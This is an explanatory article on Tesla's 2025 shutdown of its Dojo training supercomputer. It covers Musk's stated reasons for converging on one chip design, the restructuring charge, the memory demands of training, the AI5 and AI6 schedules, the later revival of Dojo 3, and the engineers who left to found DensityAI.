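# Tesla's 2025 shutdown of the Dojo supercomputer and the departure of its team

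## Dojo and its closure in August 2025

In August 2025, Tesla closed Dojo, its project to design its own chips and supercomputers for training self-driving software. The project's head, Peter Bannon, left the company, and about 20 Dojo staff had already gone to DensityAI, a startup founded by former Dojo leaders. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company had chosen to use one chip design for both cars and training. Others attributed the closure to delays and the loss of staff.

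### Training on video from customers' cars

Tesla wanted Dojo mainly for Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software, which still requires a driver to supervise it despite the name. FSD relies on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, rather than on rules a programmer wrote.

Training means finding good values for those parameters. A computer runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large amount of data. Companies train networks in data centres, often on thousands of chips at once. Inference means running the finished network, whose parameters no longer change. In a car, a chip must compute the network's output for each new set of camera images within a fraction of a second, using only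 the power the car can spare. Tesla already designed its own inference chips. Its cars used AI4 in 2025, with AI5 and AI6 to follow. With Dojo, Tesla set out to make the training computer as well.

Tesla's approach to automated driving requires a great deal of training. Waymo and several other companies fit their cars with redundant sensors and run them in carefully mapped areas. *Elon Musk says Tesla will spend $1 billion to build a ‘Dojo’* (Hetzner, 2023) explains that Musk instead wanted cars that could drive anywhere on camera data alone. Tesla's networks therefore have to learn from footage much of what other companies' cars get from maps and extra sensors. Tesla collects this footage from customers' cars. By July 2023 it was training on some 300 million miles of driving data from those cars, and Musk told analysts that the company would reach autonomy sooner with more computing power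 for training.

He had given an example of this kind of learning at a Tesla event on autonomous driving on 22 April 2019. A network trained on how people drive could predict the course of a road around a corner, beyond what the cameras could see. Musk first mentioned Dojo in public at the same event, which CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) recorded. He called it a "super powerful training computer" and said its goal was "unsupervised massive training of vast amounts of video". Unsupervised training uses data that people have not labelled, which matters at Tesla's scale because people could label only a small part of what millions of cars record.

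### Why Tesla designed a chip while buying Nvidia's

Tesla did most of its training on graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI training chips, and kept buying them throughout the Dojo project. Musk's clearest reason for building an alternative was that Nvidia could not deliver enough GPUs. Hetzner reported that on a July 2023 earnings call, Musk said that with enough GPUs "we might not need Dojo", and that Tesla would take Nvidia's hardware as fast as Nvidia could ship it. At the time, Musk was prepared to spend well over $1 billion on Dojo.

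Cost was another reason. Tesla expected its own design to make training considerably cheaper, because a chip that only has to train networks on video can leave out much of what a general-purpose processor includes. heise's *Tesla discontinues in-house AI project Dojo* (2025) reports that Tesla also hoped to become independent of Nvidia, and that Musk originally justified the project by pointing out that most supercomputers were general-purpose machines.

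Dojo would no longer be needed to make up for a shortage of Nvidia's chips once the shortage ended, and it would save money only if Tesla's chips kept pace with each new generation of Nvidia's. Musk said in October 2022 that he was not sure Dojo would turn out better than buying Nvidia's chips. In January 2024 he described a "dual path of Nvidia and Dojo" and called Dojo "a long shot", worth taking because the possible payoff was very high. Dojo was thus a hedge from early on, and Tesla could drop it without halting FSD training.

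### From first mention to production

Tesla presented Dojo in detail in August 2021 at AI Day, a promotional event. Ganesh Venkataramanan, who led the project, told the audience that Musk had asked "a few years back" for a very fast training computer. According to TweakTown's transcript, the team aimed for the best training performance, support for larger and more complex networks, and low power use and cost. Tesla also showed the D1, the training chip it had designed for the first-generation machine, Dojo 1. *Dances With Robots*, a news item on the event, reported that Tesla planned to link 3,000 of these chips and claimed that Dojo would process vision data four times as fast as existing systems. Tesla promised the first cluster for 2022.

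Dojo entered production use in mid-2023, later than promised. Tesla installed Dojo 1 in a data centre in Buffalo, New York. Morgan Stanley estimated that year that Dojo could eventually add $500 billion to Tesla's market value. In November 2023, Venkataramanan left after five years in charge. In *Tesla’s push into supercomputers, potentially worth $500 billion in added market value*, Ludlow and Gurman (2023) described the departure as a setback to the company's self-driving work. Bannon, already Tesla's senior chip designer, then ran the project until it ended.

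### July 2025: Dojo 2 in the plan, AI6 under contract

On Tesla's earnings call of 23 July 2025, two weeks before the closure, Musk said that the company would ramp up Dojo 2, the second generation, the following year. Red Hot Cyber gives the promised scale as "100,000 H100s". Computing capacity is often stated as the number of Nvidia H100 training chips that would do the same work, and the result depends on the numerical precision assumed.

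For comparison, Fortune (2025), reporting on the same quarter's results, put Tesla's existing capacity at the equivalent of 67,000 H100s, after Tesla expanded Cortex, its data centre in Austin, Texas, by nearly a third. If both figures are based on the same conversion, Dojo 2 would have supplied about one and a half times as much computing power as Tesla then had. Musk was describing a main source of training capacity rather than a side experiment.

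On the same call, Musk said Tesla wanted to find a convergence between Dojo 3 and the AI6 inference chip, "where it's basically the same chip". Two weeks later he gave this as his reason for the closure. Dojo 2 was a separate design and was to go ahead first. Electrek's *Elon Musk confirms he killed Tesla Dojo, but his reason raises eyebrows* (2025) quotes him from about the same time as saying that Dojo 2 was good and Dojo 3 would be great.

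On 28 July, five days after the call, Samsung Electronics announced a 22.8 trillion won ($16.5 billion) contract to make chips. The contract runs from 24 July 2025 to 31 December 2033, according to Outlook Business. Samsung withheld the customer's name, citing confidentiality, but Musk then identified it on X as Tesla. He wrote that Samsung's new factory in Taylor, Texas, would make the AI6 chip, and that the announced sum was "just the bare minimum", with actual output likely to be several times higher.

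TTNews' *Samsung to Make Tesla AI Chips in $16.5 Billion Deal* (2025) also gives Musk's account of the order of Tesla's chips. Samsung made AI4, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would make AI5, whose design he said was just finished, and Samsung would make AI6. The article presents AI6 as the basis of Tesla's future driving hardware and does not mention Dojo. But by the end of July, Tesla had a manufacturer for AI6 and had committed many billions of dollars to the chip, which Musk had just proposed to share with Dojo 3. According to heise, there were rumours in early August that the chipmaker Intel might assemble AI6 chips into Dojo boards.

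### August 2025: the closure

The first sign of trouble was a Bloomberg report on 6 August that former leaders of Tesla's supercomputer programme had started DensityAI, a company for data centre services in industries from cars to robotics. The company was still operating in secret and was in talks to raise hundreds of millions of dollars. The report, published by Bloomberg Law as *Former Tesla Executives Create Data Center Firm DensityAI* (2025), relied on anonymous sources. DensityAI did not comment.

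Bloomberg's report on Dojo itself followed the next day, Thursday 7 August, and Reuters' *Tesla disbands Dojo supercomputer team, Bloomberg News reports* (2025) relayed it that afternoon. The full text of Bloomberg's report is available as TTNews' *Tesla Disbands Dojo Team in Blow to AI Autonomous Effort* (2025). Bloomberg wrote that Musk had ordered the effort shut down and that Bannon was leaving. The team had recently lost about 20 workers to DensityAI, and Tesla was reassigning the rest to other data centre and computing projects. The company planned to rely more on outside suppliers, including Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) for computing power and Samsung for manufacturing. Bloomberg's sources for all of this did not want to be named discussing internal matters. Neither Tesla nor Bannon responded to the reporters.

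Musk responded on X on 8 August, writing that it made no sense for Tesla to divide its resources between two quite different chip designs. He said that AI5, AI6 and their successors "will be excellent for inference and at least pretty good for training", and that all effort was going into them. The post effectively confirmed the closure, although it did not name Dojo, Bannon or DensityAI.

Musk was more direct on 10 August, writing that once it was clear that "all paths converged to AI6", he "had to shut down Dojo and make some tough personnel choices". He called Dojo 2 "an evolutionary dead end" and said Dojo 3 would survive in a sense, as a board carrying a large number of AI6 chips. On an earnings call eighteen days earlier, he had said he planned to bring Dojo 2 into large-scale use.

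Musk's posts confirmed only part of Bloomberg's account. He acknowledged that he had closed Dojo, that Dojo 2 was over and that the closure affected staff. Samsung's role as the maker of AI6 was already public. In August 2025, only Bloomberg's anonymous sources supported the figure of about 20 departures, Bannon's exit, the reassignment of the remaining staff and the plan to buy more from Nvidia and AMD. Those sources deserve some credit because they were right about the shutdown, the most surprising item, before Musk commented on it, and he disputed none of the rest. However, they left the circumstances of Bannon's exit unclear. Electrek pointed out that he might have resigned or been one of Musk's "tough personnel choices".

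Tesla planned to keep relying on Nvidia, whose chips it had bought throughout the Dojo project. Its 67,000 H100 equivalents were in place before the closure. By closing Dojo in August, Tesla gave up the prospect of adding a comparable amount of capacity of its own design in 2026.

### The $238 million charge

Tesla's quarterly report for July to September, *Form 10-Q* (2025), which Musk and the chief financial officer certified on 22 October, includes a charge of $238 million under "Restructuring and other". Tesla explained that it had begun taking steps to cut costs and improve efficiency "through convergence of AI chip design efforts". The expenses related to supercomputer assets, contract terminations and employee terminations.

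Tesla did not name Dojo in explaining the charge, but the description and timing fit the project closely. Tesla also did not divide the sum among the three kinds of expense, so most of it could be hardware that had lost its use, payments to suppliers for cancelled orders, or severance pay. The sum does not measure what Dojo cost over its lifetime. A charge of this kind covers the remaining book value of assets and the expense of ending commitments, while the salaries of the engineers who had worked on the project since 2019 went into the research budgets of earlier years.

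The amount was noticeable but manageable for Tesla. Without it, operating income for the quarter would have been $1.86 billion instead of $1.62 billion. Tesla spent nearly seven times that amount, $1.63 billion, on research and development that quarter. More costs may have followed, since Tesla wrote that it had "initiated" these actions, whereas the next paragraph of the filing described its spring 2024 layoffs as "initiated and substantially completed".

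According to the filing, Tesla dismissed some employees as part of the change in chip design, as Musk's phrase about personnel had implied. Bloomberg's sources had said in August that Tesla was moving the remaining Dojo staff to other projects, which suggested that none of them had lost their jobs. The filing does not specify how many people Tesla dismissed or which teams they worked on, so Tesla may still have reassigned most of the staff.

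## Musk's explanation: one chip design for driving and training

Musk's explanation concerns how best to use a limited number of chip designers. Every new chip needs its own circuits, layout, testing and software, and that work costs roughly the same whether the factory makes thousands of chips or millions. A training computer needs thousands of chips, such as the 3,000 D1s Tesla planned for an ExaPOD, the full-size unit of Dojo 1. Cars and robots could use millions. With one design for all of them, Tesla could spread the cost over far more chips, and every improvement to the car chip would also benefit its training computer. Tesla had also just committed to AI6 through the Samsung contract, so it would be paying for that design with or without Dojo.

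Musk therefore needed to claim only that AI5 and AI6 would be "at least pretty good for training". Even if they were worse at training than Nvidia's chips or Dojo 2, they could be the better choice for Tesla because it was already paying to design them. His phrase "evolutionary dead end" also makes sense if AI6 took the place of the chip planned for Dojo 3, since little that Tesla built for Dojo 2 would then carry over to a later generation.

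Musk proposed a board of many chips as a kind of Dojo 3. In a post quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Reacts To Report Tesla Is Pulling Plug On Dojo Supercomputer*, he wrote that it could cut the complexity and cost of network cabling "by a few orders of magnitude", whether Tesla used it for inference or training.

Musk was still making the argument a month later, in a post quoted in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla’s AI5 & AI6 to be the best AI chips by far*. He wrote that with one chip architecture instead of two, "all our silicon talent is focused on making 1 incredible chip", and called the decision a "no-brainer in retrospect". His reference to the chip designers fits the end of Dojo better than it fits the blog's interpretation, which was that he meant the number of chips on a car's circuit board. That number also falls from two to one with AI5.

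Musk raised the idea of merging Dojo 3 and AI6 on the July earnings call, before the shutdown. According to TechSpot, he wanted to avoid spreading resources too thin. Bloomberg had not yet reported on the team's troubles, so he did not invent the argument to answer that report. But in July he wanted the two lines to merge at the third generation, after Dojo 2, even though the objection to scaling two designs already applied to Dojo 2. His August posts did not explain what had changed in two weeks.

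### Why training asks more of a chip

During inference, data passes through a network in one direction. The chip computes the first layer from the camera images, uses the result to compute the second, and so on to the output. It can discard each layer's results, called activations, as soon as the next layer has used them, so it needs memory mainly for the parameters, also called weights. 8-bit numbers are often precise enough for those.

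Training adds a second, backward pass. After measuring the error in the output, the chip works back through the layers to compute a gradient for every weight, which is a number showing how strongly, and in which direction, a small change in that weight would change the error. This calculation uses the activations from the forward pass, so the chip has to store them or compute them again. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on an example takes about three times as much as inference on it.

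An optimizer then turns the gradients into changes to the weights. Adam, one of the most widely used, keeps two running averages for each weight *w*. One, *m*, follows the gradient *g*, and the other, *v*, follows its square:

*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

*w* ← *w* − η*m* / (√*v* + ε)

β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, η sets the step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The full method also corrects the averages during the first steps. Dividing by √*v* makes steps smaller, relative to the gradients, for weights whose gradients are consistently large. The chip has to store *m* and *v* for every weight between steps.

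Training also needs finer numbers. A single update may be thousands of times smaller than the weight it changes, and in a 16-bit format the sum can round back to the old value, so that the network learns nothing from the step. In mixed-precision training, the chip therefore does most of its arithmetic in 16 bits but keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights for the updates. For a network of 10 billion parameters, a common arrangement with Adam needs this much memory:

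| Stored during training | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights, 16-bit | 2 | 20 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 20 GB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 40 GB |
| Adam's average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 40 GB |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 40 GB |
| **Sum** | **16** | **160 GB** |

For inference, the same network needs about 10 GB to store its weights at 8 bits each. Training needs sixteen times as much memory, not counting activations, which can add a great deal more for long video sequences.

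AI5 has about 96 GB of memory, according to *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026). One chip could easily run the network in this example but could not train it in the usual way. Two chips could hold the 160 GB, leaving 32 GB for activations.

Within days of the shutdown, Electrek argued that using one chip for both training and inference "doesn't sound like an optimal solution", because training needs high numerical precision while inference needs quick responses and a lot of computation per watt. The site conceded that it was possible, and Nvidia sells the same GPUs for both jobs. 凤凰网's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026), a Chinese account of Tesla's latest chip plans, lists Nvidia's current Rubin GPU at 50 quadrillion operations per second in inference and 35 quadrillion in training, both with 4-bit numbers.

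But Nvidia designs those GPUs for data centres, where customers pay for large, fast memory and wide links between chips. Musk wanted to start from a chip for cars and robots. Each feature Tesla added to AI6 for training would take up silicon, and perhaps power, in every car and robot with the chip. Without those features, AI6 would be a weaker training chip. Musk expected the savings from a shared design to outweigh that loss, which is plausible for moderately sized networks but harder to defend as they grow.

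### What many linked chips can make up for

Memory capacity is the easiest shortage to fix by adding chips. Sixteen chips could split the 160 GB, each storing 10 GB and fetching the rest from its neighbours as needed. Adding chips also increases their total computing speed and the total speed at which they read their own memory.

It might not take many AI6 chips to match one large GPU on paper. Tesla expects AI6 to have 80 times the performance of AI4, which 凤凰网 converts into 17 to 46 quadrillion operations per second. That is probably too high. Tesla's figure for AI5 is 40 times AI4, which Musk has explained as an eightfold gain in computing capacity multiplied by a fivefold gain from optimising the silicon. He has also said that AI6 would have about twice the performance of AI5. If Tesla reached 80 by doubling 40, AI6 would have about 16 times AI4's raw capacity, or 3.5 to 9 quadrillion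 operations per second. Nvidia's Rubin performs 17.5 quadrillion with 8-bit numbers, so two to five AI6 chips would match one Rubin, which could be a good bargain if each chip were cheap enough.

Communication between the chips limits the benefit of this approach. In the simplest form of parallel training, each chip, or small group of chips, holds a full copy of the network and processes different examples, and the copies must average their gradients before the next step. For the network of 10 billion parameters, the gradients come to 20 GB, and with a standard method each copy sends almost twice that, about 40 GB, at every step. This takes 0.8 seconds over a network link of 50 GB per second, and about 0.09 seconds over links of 450 GB per second, the speed in each direction between H100s in one server. Engineers can avoid part of the delay by sending some gradients while the chips are still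 computing others, but slow links still leave expensive chips idle.

Musk's board is a sensible answer to this, since short connections on a board can be faster and cheaper than cables. His estimate of the savings looks too high. If each chip would otherwise need its own cable to a network switch, putting 16 chips on a board with one cable cuts the number of cables by a factor of 16. Cutting it by "a few orders of magnitude" would require hundreds of chips on a board to share one cable or a handful, which would slow down any training spread over several boards. The chips would also need fast built-in connections, which would be useless in a car with one AI5 chip. Dojo 1 had the opposite balance. TechInsights' *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training* describes its D1 chip as having extraordinary bandwidth between chips but no interface to external memory.

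Adding chips does not change which number formats they support. If AI6 computes quickly only in low-precision integers, small gradients will be as much of a problem on a thousand chips as on one. As 凤凰网 notes, Tesla has not disclosed which formats AI6 supports, so nobody outside the company can yet check whether the chip will be "pretty good for training".

### The AI5 and AI6 schedules

The plan also depended on when AI5 and AI6 would arrive, and Tesla repeatedly changed the dates for both. The table draws on Electrek's list of past promises, Tesla North's *Tesla AI5 Chip Coming in 2027, AI6 to Follow in 2028* (2025) and EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw*, among other sources.

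| Reported in | AI5 | AI6 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | In cars in the second half of 2025 | | Electrek |
| July 2025 | Design "finished" | | Electrek |
| August 2025 | Manufacture from the end of 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | TechSpot |
| November 2025 | Volume production in mid-2027 | Mass production by mid-2028 | Electrek, Tesla North |
| January 2026 | Design "almost done" | Early stages | Electrek |
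| March 2026 | | Late 2027 at the earliest | Electrek |
| Late 2026 | Volume production in April 2027 | 2029 or 2030 | EconoTimes, 凤凰网 |

The TSMC version of AI5 reached tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory, on 15 April 2026, nine months after Musk had called the design finished. Samsung was also to make AI5, in a more advanced process that required a different physical layout. Shilov (2026) reported in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* that Samsung's version taped out only in July. Tesla wanted its software to run identically on both versions. The single architecture thus required two rounds of layout work, though less work than two unrelated chips would have required.

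The delays weaken Musk's case for closing Dojo when he did. He cancelled a training computer due in 2026 in favour of chips that will not be in volume production before 2027. In the meantime Tesla had to rely on Nvidia, and in March 2026 Poddar (2026) reported in *Why Elon Musk is still buying Nvidia chips despite Tesla’s AI5 push* that Tesla expected to go on buying Nvidia's hardware at scale. But the delays also suggest that Tesla's designers were overstretched in the summer of 2025, which fits Musk's argument about divided resources, and Dojo 2 might have been delayed as well.

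### Dojo 3 returns as a separate chip

On 18 January 2026, five months after the shutdown, Musk wrote in a recruitment post that Tesla would restart work on Dojo 3 because the AI5 design was now "in good shape". He asked applicants to send three bullet points on the hardest technical problems they had solved. The post was reproduced by TechNews, a Chinese-language technology site.

At first the revived Dojo 3 seemed to belong to the shared family of chips. In another post that day, quoted in TechSpot's *Tesla restarts Dojo AI project after shutdown*, Musk assigned AI5 to cars and to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, AI6 to Optimus and data centres, and "AI7/Dojo3" to computing in space. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk restarts Dojo3 space supercomputer project* took him to mean that Dojo 3 would use AI5, AI6 or AI7 chips. In August he had described a large computer made of Tesla's ordinary chips,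 so the restart did not yet contradict him.

Signs that the single design was splitting appeared in the spring. In March, Musk announced Terafab, a chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX, his rocket company, would build in Austin. S&P Global's *Tesla and SpaceX to build advanced chip facility Terafab in Austin* (2026) describes two plants, one for a chip used in cars and Optimus and the other for a different chip used in SpaceX's data centres in space. When AI5 taped out in April, Musk listed AI6 and Dojo 3 separately among the work in progress ("AI6, Dojo3 & other exciting chips"), according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk reveals Tesla’s powerful new AI5 chip*.

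The roadmap Tesla disclosed in November 2026 is the clearest evidence against convergence. It presents AI5 and AI6 as inference chips and Dojo 3, or D3, as a training chip. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* reports that D3 will drop the earlier reliance on SRAM, the fast but small memory on the chip itself. It will instead combine chiplets, which are smaller pieces of silicon, with HBM, stacks of larger memory beside the processor. HBM suits training because it can hold large amounts of weights and optimizer state and deliver them quickly, but it is expensive and therefore hard to justify in a mass-produced car.

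Tesla thus plans to scale two quite different chip designs, which Musk had said made no sense. The designs could still have some circuits in common if Tesla reused AI6's computing circuits in D3's chiplets and changed only the memory and connections, but the company has not said that it will. ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026) notes that Tesla gave no computing power, memory size, manufacturing process or date for the chip. The site also expects at least some versions to withstand radiation in space. Musk's explanation in August 2025 did not mention orbital data centres, so this new use may partly explain the change of plan.

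The planned uses of AI5 are mixed evidence for Musk's explanation. In April he said that the chip would go first to Optimus and to "supercomputer clusters", and that AI4 was good enough for driving. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4足以实现“超人驾驶”，AI5优先留给Optimus机器人* (2026), he said much the same on the first-quarter earnings call, where he specified training clusters. Some outlets date that statement to 22 November 2026. But in his reply on X that day, as Faisal quotes it, Musk gave only the robot as the chip's destination: "It's going to Optimus. Cars will remain at AI4."

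If Tesla does train networks on AI5, it will be using one design for robots and training, as Musk promised. Tesla expects AI5 to draw 250 to 800 watts depending on the application, which suits a chip meant for both mobile machines and data centres. Cars were to supply much of the volume that made a shared design attractive, but they are staying on AI4, so the savings now depend on how many robots Tesla can build.

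### The shutdown as a pause to finish AI5

Musk's comments in January 2026 suggest that Tesla stopped Dojo until AI5 was nearly done because it had too few chip designers to develop both at once. This is a simpler explanation than convergence. He made the restart conditional on AI5 being "in good shape", an odd condition if the shared design had made a separate Dojo unnecessary. Tesla North's *Tesla Reboots Dojo After Musk’s ‘Hardcore’ AI Breakthrough* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "solving AI5 was existential to Tesla" and that he had worked on the chip every Saturday for several months.

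The AI5 schedule supports this reading. Musk called the design finished in July 2025 but "almost done" in January 2026, so it evidently needed a lot of work in between, and the shutdown came at the start of that period. The reading also fits his objection to dividing Tesla's resources. It is compatible with the rival explanation too, since losing about 20 engineers would have worsened a shortage of designers.

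Some of the evidence does not fit a pause, however. Musk called Dojo 2 a dead end, and part of Tesla's $238 million charge covered ending contracts and dismissing staff, which companies do not usually do for a project they expect to resume within months. In August, Musk also praised AI5, writing that it improved on AI4 more than any new chip version he had heard of had improved on its predecessor. He called the chip an existential problem only after its design was nearly complete, when that description made the closure look like a sound decision. At most, Tesla paused its work on a dedicated training chip. It abandoned Dojo 2 for good, and the Dojo 3 on the November 2026 roadmap is a different machine from the board of AI6 chips that Musk had offered as its successor.

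## The engineers who left and DensityAI

Some journalists wrote that Tesla gave up on Dojo because the people who could build it had left. Electrek's *Tesla’s Dojo supercomputer looks dead as more execs leave for competing startup*, published before Musk had responded to Bloomberg's report, described him as killing the project after "a mass exodus of talent" and years of delays. TechYes' *Tesla dojo ai talent exodus elon musk*, a repost of an analysis from The Verge, also blamed delays and departures.

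In his article, Electrek editor Fred Lambert was unsure how the shutdown and the departures were connected. He wondered whether Bloomberg had merely inferred the shutdown from the departures, a possibility Musk soon ruled out in his posts. The alternative, Lambert wrote, was that Musk had either lied when he promised Dojo 2 in July or changed his mind within weeks. Lambert did not think the end of Dojo was a big loss, because Tesla's inference chips had always been more important. He was more concerned about the number of talented people leaving Tesla as a whole.

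### Dojo's leaders

Tesla first hired Jim Keller, a celebrated processor designer, to lead its chip work. He left in April 2018. In *Tesla's Autopilot Ambitions Just Took Another Big Hit*, Meyer (2018) counted him as another key executive lost. Dojo was only beginning then, so his exit does little to explain the project's closure seven years later.

Ganesh Venkataramanan had much more influence on the project. According to NDTV's *Meet Ex-Tesla Executive Ganesh Venkataramanan, Indian-Origin Engineer Building DensityAI*, he began designing chips at Analog Devices in 1998 and then spent almost 15 years at AMD, where he managed more than 200 engineers. His speaker biography for RAISE Summit, an AI conference, credits him with delivering AMD's Opteron, the first 64-bit processor in the x86 family used in most PCs and servers, and with work on AMD's later Zen designs. He joined Tesla in 2016,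 built its chip team from scratch and oversaw its first self-driving computer. Starting in 2018, he took Dojo from concept to production. He therefore probably hired or managed many of the engineers who later joined him at DensityAI.

At least one other member of the group left around the same time as Venkataramanan, in November 2023. Ludlow and Gurman could not learn why either of them left.

Venkataramanan's successor, Peter Bannon, had helped design the D1. He came to Tesla from Apple in 2016, after working on the processors for the iPhone 5 and 5s. Dojo continued under him for another 21 months.

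Bannon also oversaw Tesla's other chips, according to Electrek. Closing Dojo would have left him with AI5 and AI6, the larger part of his job, so the closure alone does not explain why he left. Neither he nor Tesla has given a reason. No outlet appears to have reported what he has done since, and the reports on DensityAI do not name him among its staff.

### DensityAI's staff and plans

Venkataramanan founded DensityAI with two other former Tesla employees, Bill Chang and Ben Floering. He is chief executive, and Chang is chief technology officer. The Verge wrote that Venkataramanan left Tesla in 2023 to start the company, but DensityAI seems to be younger than that, since Bloomberg called it "newly formed" in August 2025.

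By then, about 20 former members of the Dojo project, some of them senior, had joined DensityAI, along with engineers from other technology companies. Bloomberg's report of 6 August also names Martin Viecha, Tesla's former head of investor relations, as an adviser. The appointment was unusual for a company that had not yet announced itself, and suggests the founders expected to raise a lot of money.

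DensityAI is developing chips, hardware and software for data centres that run AI for cars, robots and software agents. NDTV describes its offer to carmakers as a ready-made system for the computing that automated driving requires, including simulation and combining data from different sensors. This is close to what Dojo did for Tesla, but Tesla would have had to recover the cost of designing each Dojo chip from its own AI training, while DensityAI can spread that cost over many customers. Musk's objection to paying for a second chip design does not apply to DensityAI, which has only one.

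DensityAI has revealed very little about its technology. The conference biography mentions only "hyper-efficient AI solutions using innovative architectures". The Information's *Startup Founded by ex-Tesla Dojo Leaders Nears $10 Billion Valuation*, from September 2026, is tagged "3D DRAM stacking", which means placing layers of memory directly on top of a processor so data travels a much shorter distance. This would be a natural choice for engineers whose last training chip had no interface to external memory. But the article is also tagged "d-Matrix", a competitor that has worked on stacked memory, so the term may refer to that company instead.

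### Shishuang Sun's move in July 2026

Almost a year after the closure, DensityAI hired another senior Tesla engineer, Shishuang Sun. Electrek's *Tesla loses another top chip engineer to ex-Dojo startup DensityAI* traces his career from his LinkedIn profile. Sun first worked on Autopilot hardware at Tesla while Keller was there, spent just over two years at Waymo, and returned in January 2021 to work on both Dojo and the car computers. Tesla promoted him to senior director of AI hardware design in April 2025. DIGITIMES's *Tesla senior chip engineer joins DensityAI as in-house plans face more strain* (2026) also reports that he joined DensityAI in July 2026 and took charge of packaging and system hardware.

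Packaging means mounting a finished piece of silicon so that power and data can get in and heat can get out. It is especially difficult for training chips, which draw a lot of power and have to sit close together. Tesla lost Sun at a bad time, three months after AI5's first tape-out and while it was planning Dojo 3. Electrek took his move as a sign of "continued bleeding", although one departure in a year is weak evidence of a trend.

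### Funding and the $10 billion valuation

DensityAI was in talks to raise hundreds of millions of dollars in August 2025. In September 2026, The Information reported that the company was in advanced talks for a round of similar size that would value it at $10 billion, citing two people familiar with the talks. Sina's *AI芯片初创企业DensityAI正进入融资谈判后期 投后估值接近100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the news dated 25 September, adds that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was in talks to lead the round. DensityAI's managers had told investors that Amazon's cloud business had agreed to buy its chips if they met certain performance targets. By early December 2026, there was no report that the round had closed.

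Investors' enthusiasm for chip startups accounts for a good deal of the valuation. Pau and Liu, in *FuriosaAI, Nuvacore, D-Matrix Join Chip Funding Spree*, found that investors were keener on these companies than they had been in years, partly because Nvidia had done a $20 billion deal with the startup Groq. In July, Etched, which makes inference-only chips, raised $300 million at a valuation of $10.3 billion, more than twice its value in December, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI chip startup Etched more than doubles valuation to $10.3B* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz took part in that round too. DensityAI's valuation shows that investors think highly of the former Dojo team, but the company's chips still have to meet Amazon's targets.

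### The unnamed company Tesla bought in 2026

In April 2026, Tesla agreed to buy an AI hardware company for up to $2 billion in stock and equity awards. Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) quietly discloses $2 billion AI hardware company acquisition* (2026) reports that Tesla disclosed the deal in a single sentence of a quarterly report, without naming the company. Basenor's *Tesla's $2B AI Hardware Acquisition* (2026) attributes to Lambert the guess that the company was DensityAI. If he was right, the deal would bring former Dojo engineers back to Tesla.

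Later events make this very unlikely. Electrek's *Tesla quietly closes its secret ~$2 billion AI hardware deal* (2026) reports that Tesla completed the purchase between April and June for $1.95 billion. In July, Sun left Tesla for DensityAI, and in September the startup was negotiating with outside investors at about five times that price. A company that Tesla already owned would have had no reason to negotiate with them.

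The deal suggests that Tesla was short of chip expertise. Tesla valued the patent and technology it acquired at only $222 million. The other $1.73 billion depends on conditions such as employees staying and Tesla successfully deploying the technology, and Tesla thought at the time that the performance targets were unlikely to be met. Electrek reasonably concludes that Tesla bought the company largely for its staff.

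### Whether the departures caused the shutdown

Bloomberg's reports place the departures before the shutdown. On 6 August 2025, its sources said that about 20 former Dojo staff had already joined DensityAI, and the next day's report said that the team had lost them "recently". Some later accounts reverse the order. The Decoder's *Tesla has shut down its Dojo supercomputer project* takes most of its facts from Bloomberg but says that the change of strategy "has led to a noticeable talent drain". In 2025 Lambert wrote that the departures came first, but a year later he wrote that Tesla had killed Dojo and then "watched the team spin up a competitor". Neither article offers new evidence for the reversed order, so Bloomberg's should stand.

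That sequence means the announced closure was not why the 20 engineers left. They may still have expected it, because nobody has published the date on which Musk ordered the shutdown, and staff can often tell that a project is in trouble long before it ends. Musk had called Dojo a long shot, and Tesla must have been negotiating the Samsung contract for AI6 for some time before July 2025. An engineer who specialised in training chips could have concluded that Tesla would focus on its car chip instead.

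If the engineers left because they feared Dojo would be closed, they must have seen signs of it early. A startup takes weeks or months to recruit 20 people, so most of them had probably decided to leave before Musk spoke of convergence on 23 July. In June he was still publicly encouraging, writing that Tesla would start bringing Dojo 2 online later that year and that a new technology needed three major iterations to become great. Any warning would have had to come from inside the company. That is quite possible, given the project's history of delays, but no former member of the team has publicly described one.

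If the departures forced the closure, Tesla's plans should have held until Musk learned how many people had gone, and then changed abruptly. The timing fits this well, since Musk promised Dojo 2 on 23 July and had ordered the shutdown by 7 August. He must already have known about the AI6 contract when he made the promise, so the contract cannot explain the reversal, but news that a large part of the team had left for a competitor could. However, he may also have known about the departures in July, since Bloomberg's "recently" could mean days or months.

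The size of the team is also unknown. Losing 20 people would cripple a group of 60, but a group of 300 could carry on unless the 20 included most of its leading designers. Tesla still had Dojo workers to reassign, and Sun, who knew the project's packaging and power systems, stayed for almost another year. Tesla therefore still had some people who could build Dojo, contrary to the strongest version of the argument.

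A shortage of engineers also does not explain why Tesla cancelled Dojo 2 instead of delaying it. AI5 ran late as well, but Tesla kept working on it. Musk must have considered Dojo more dispensable, which fits the reasons he gave in public.

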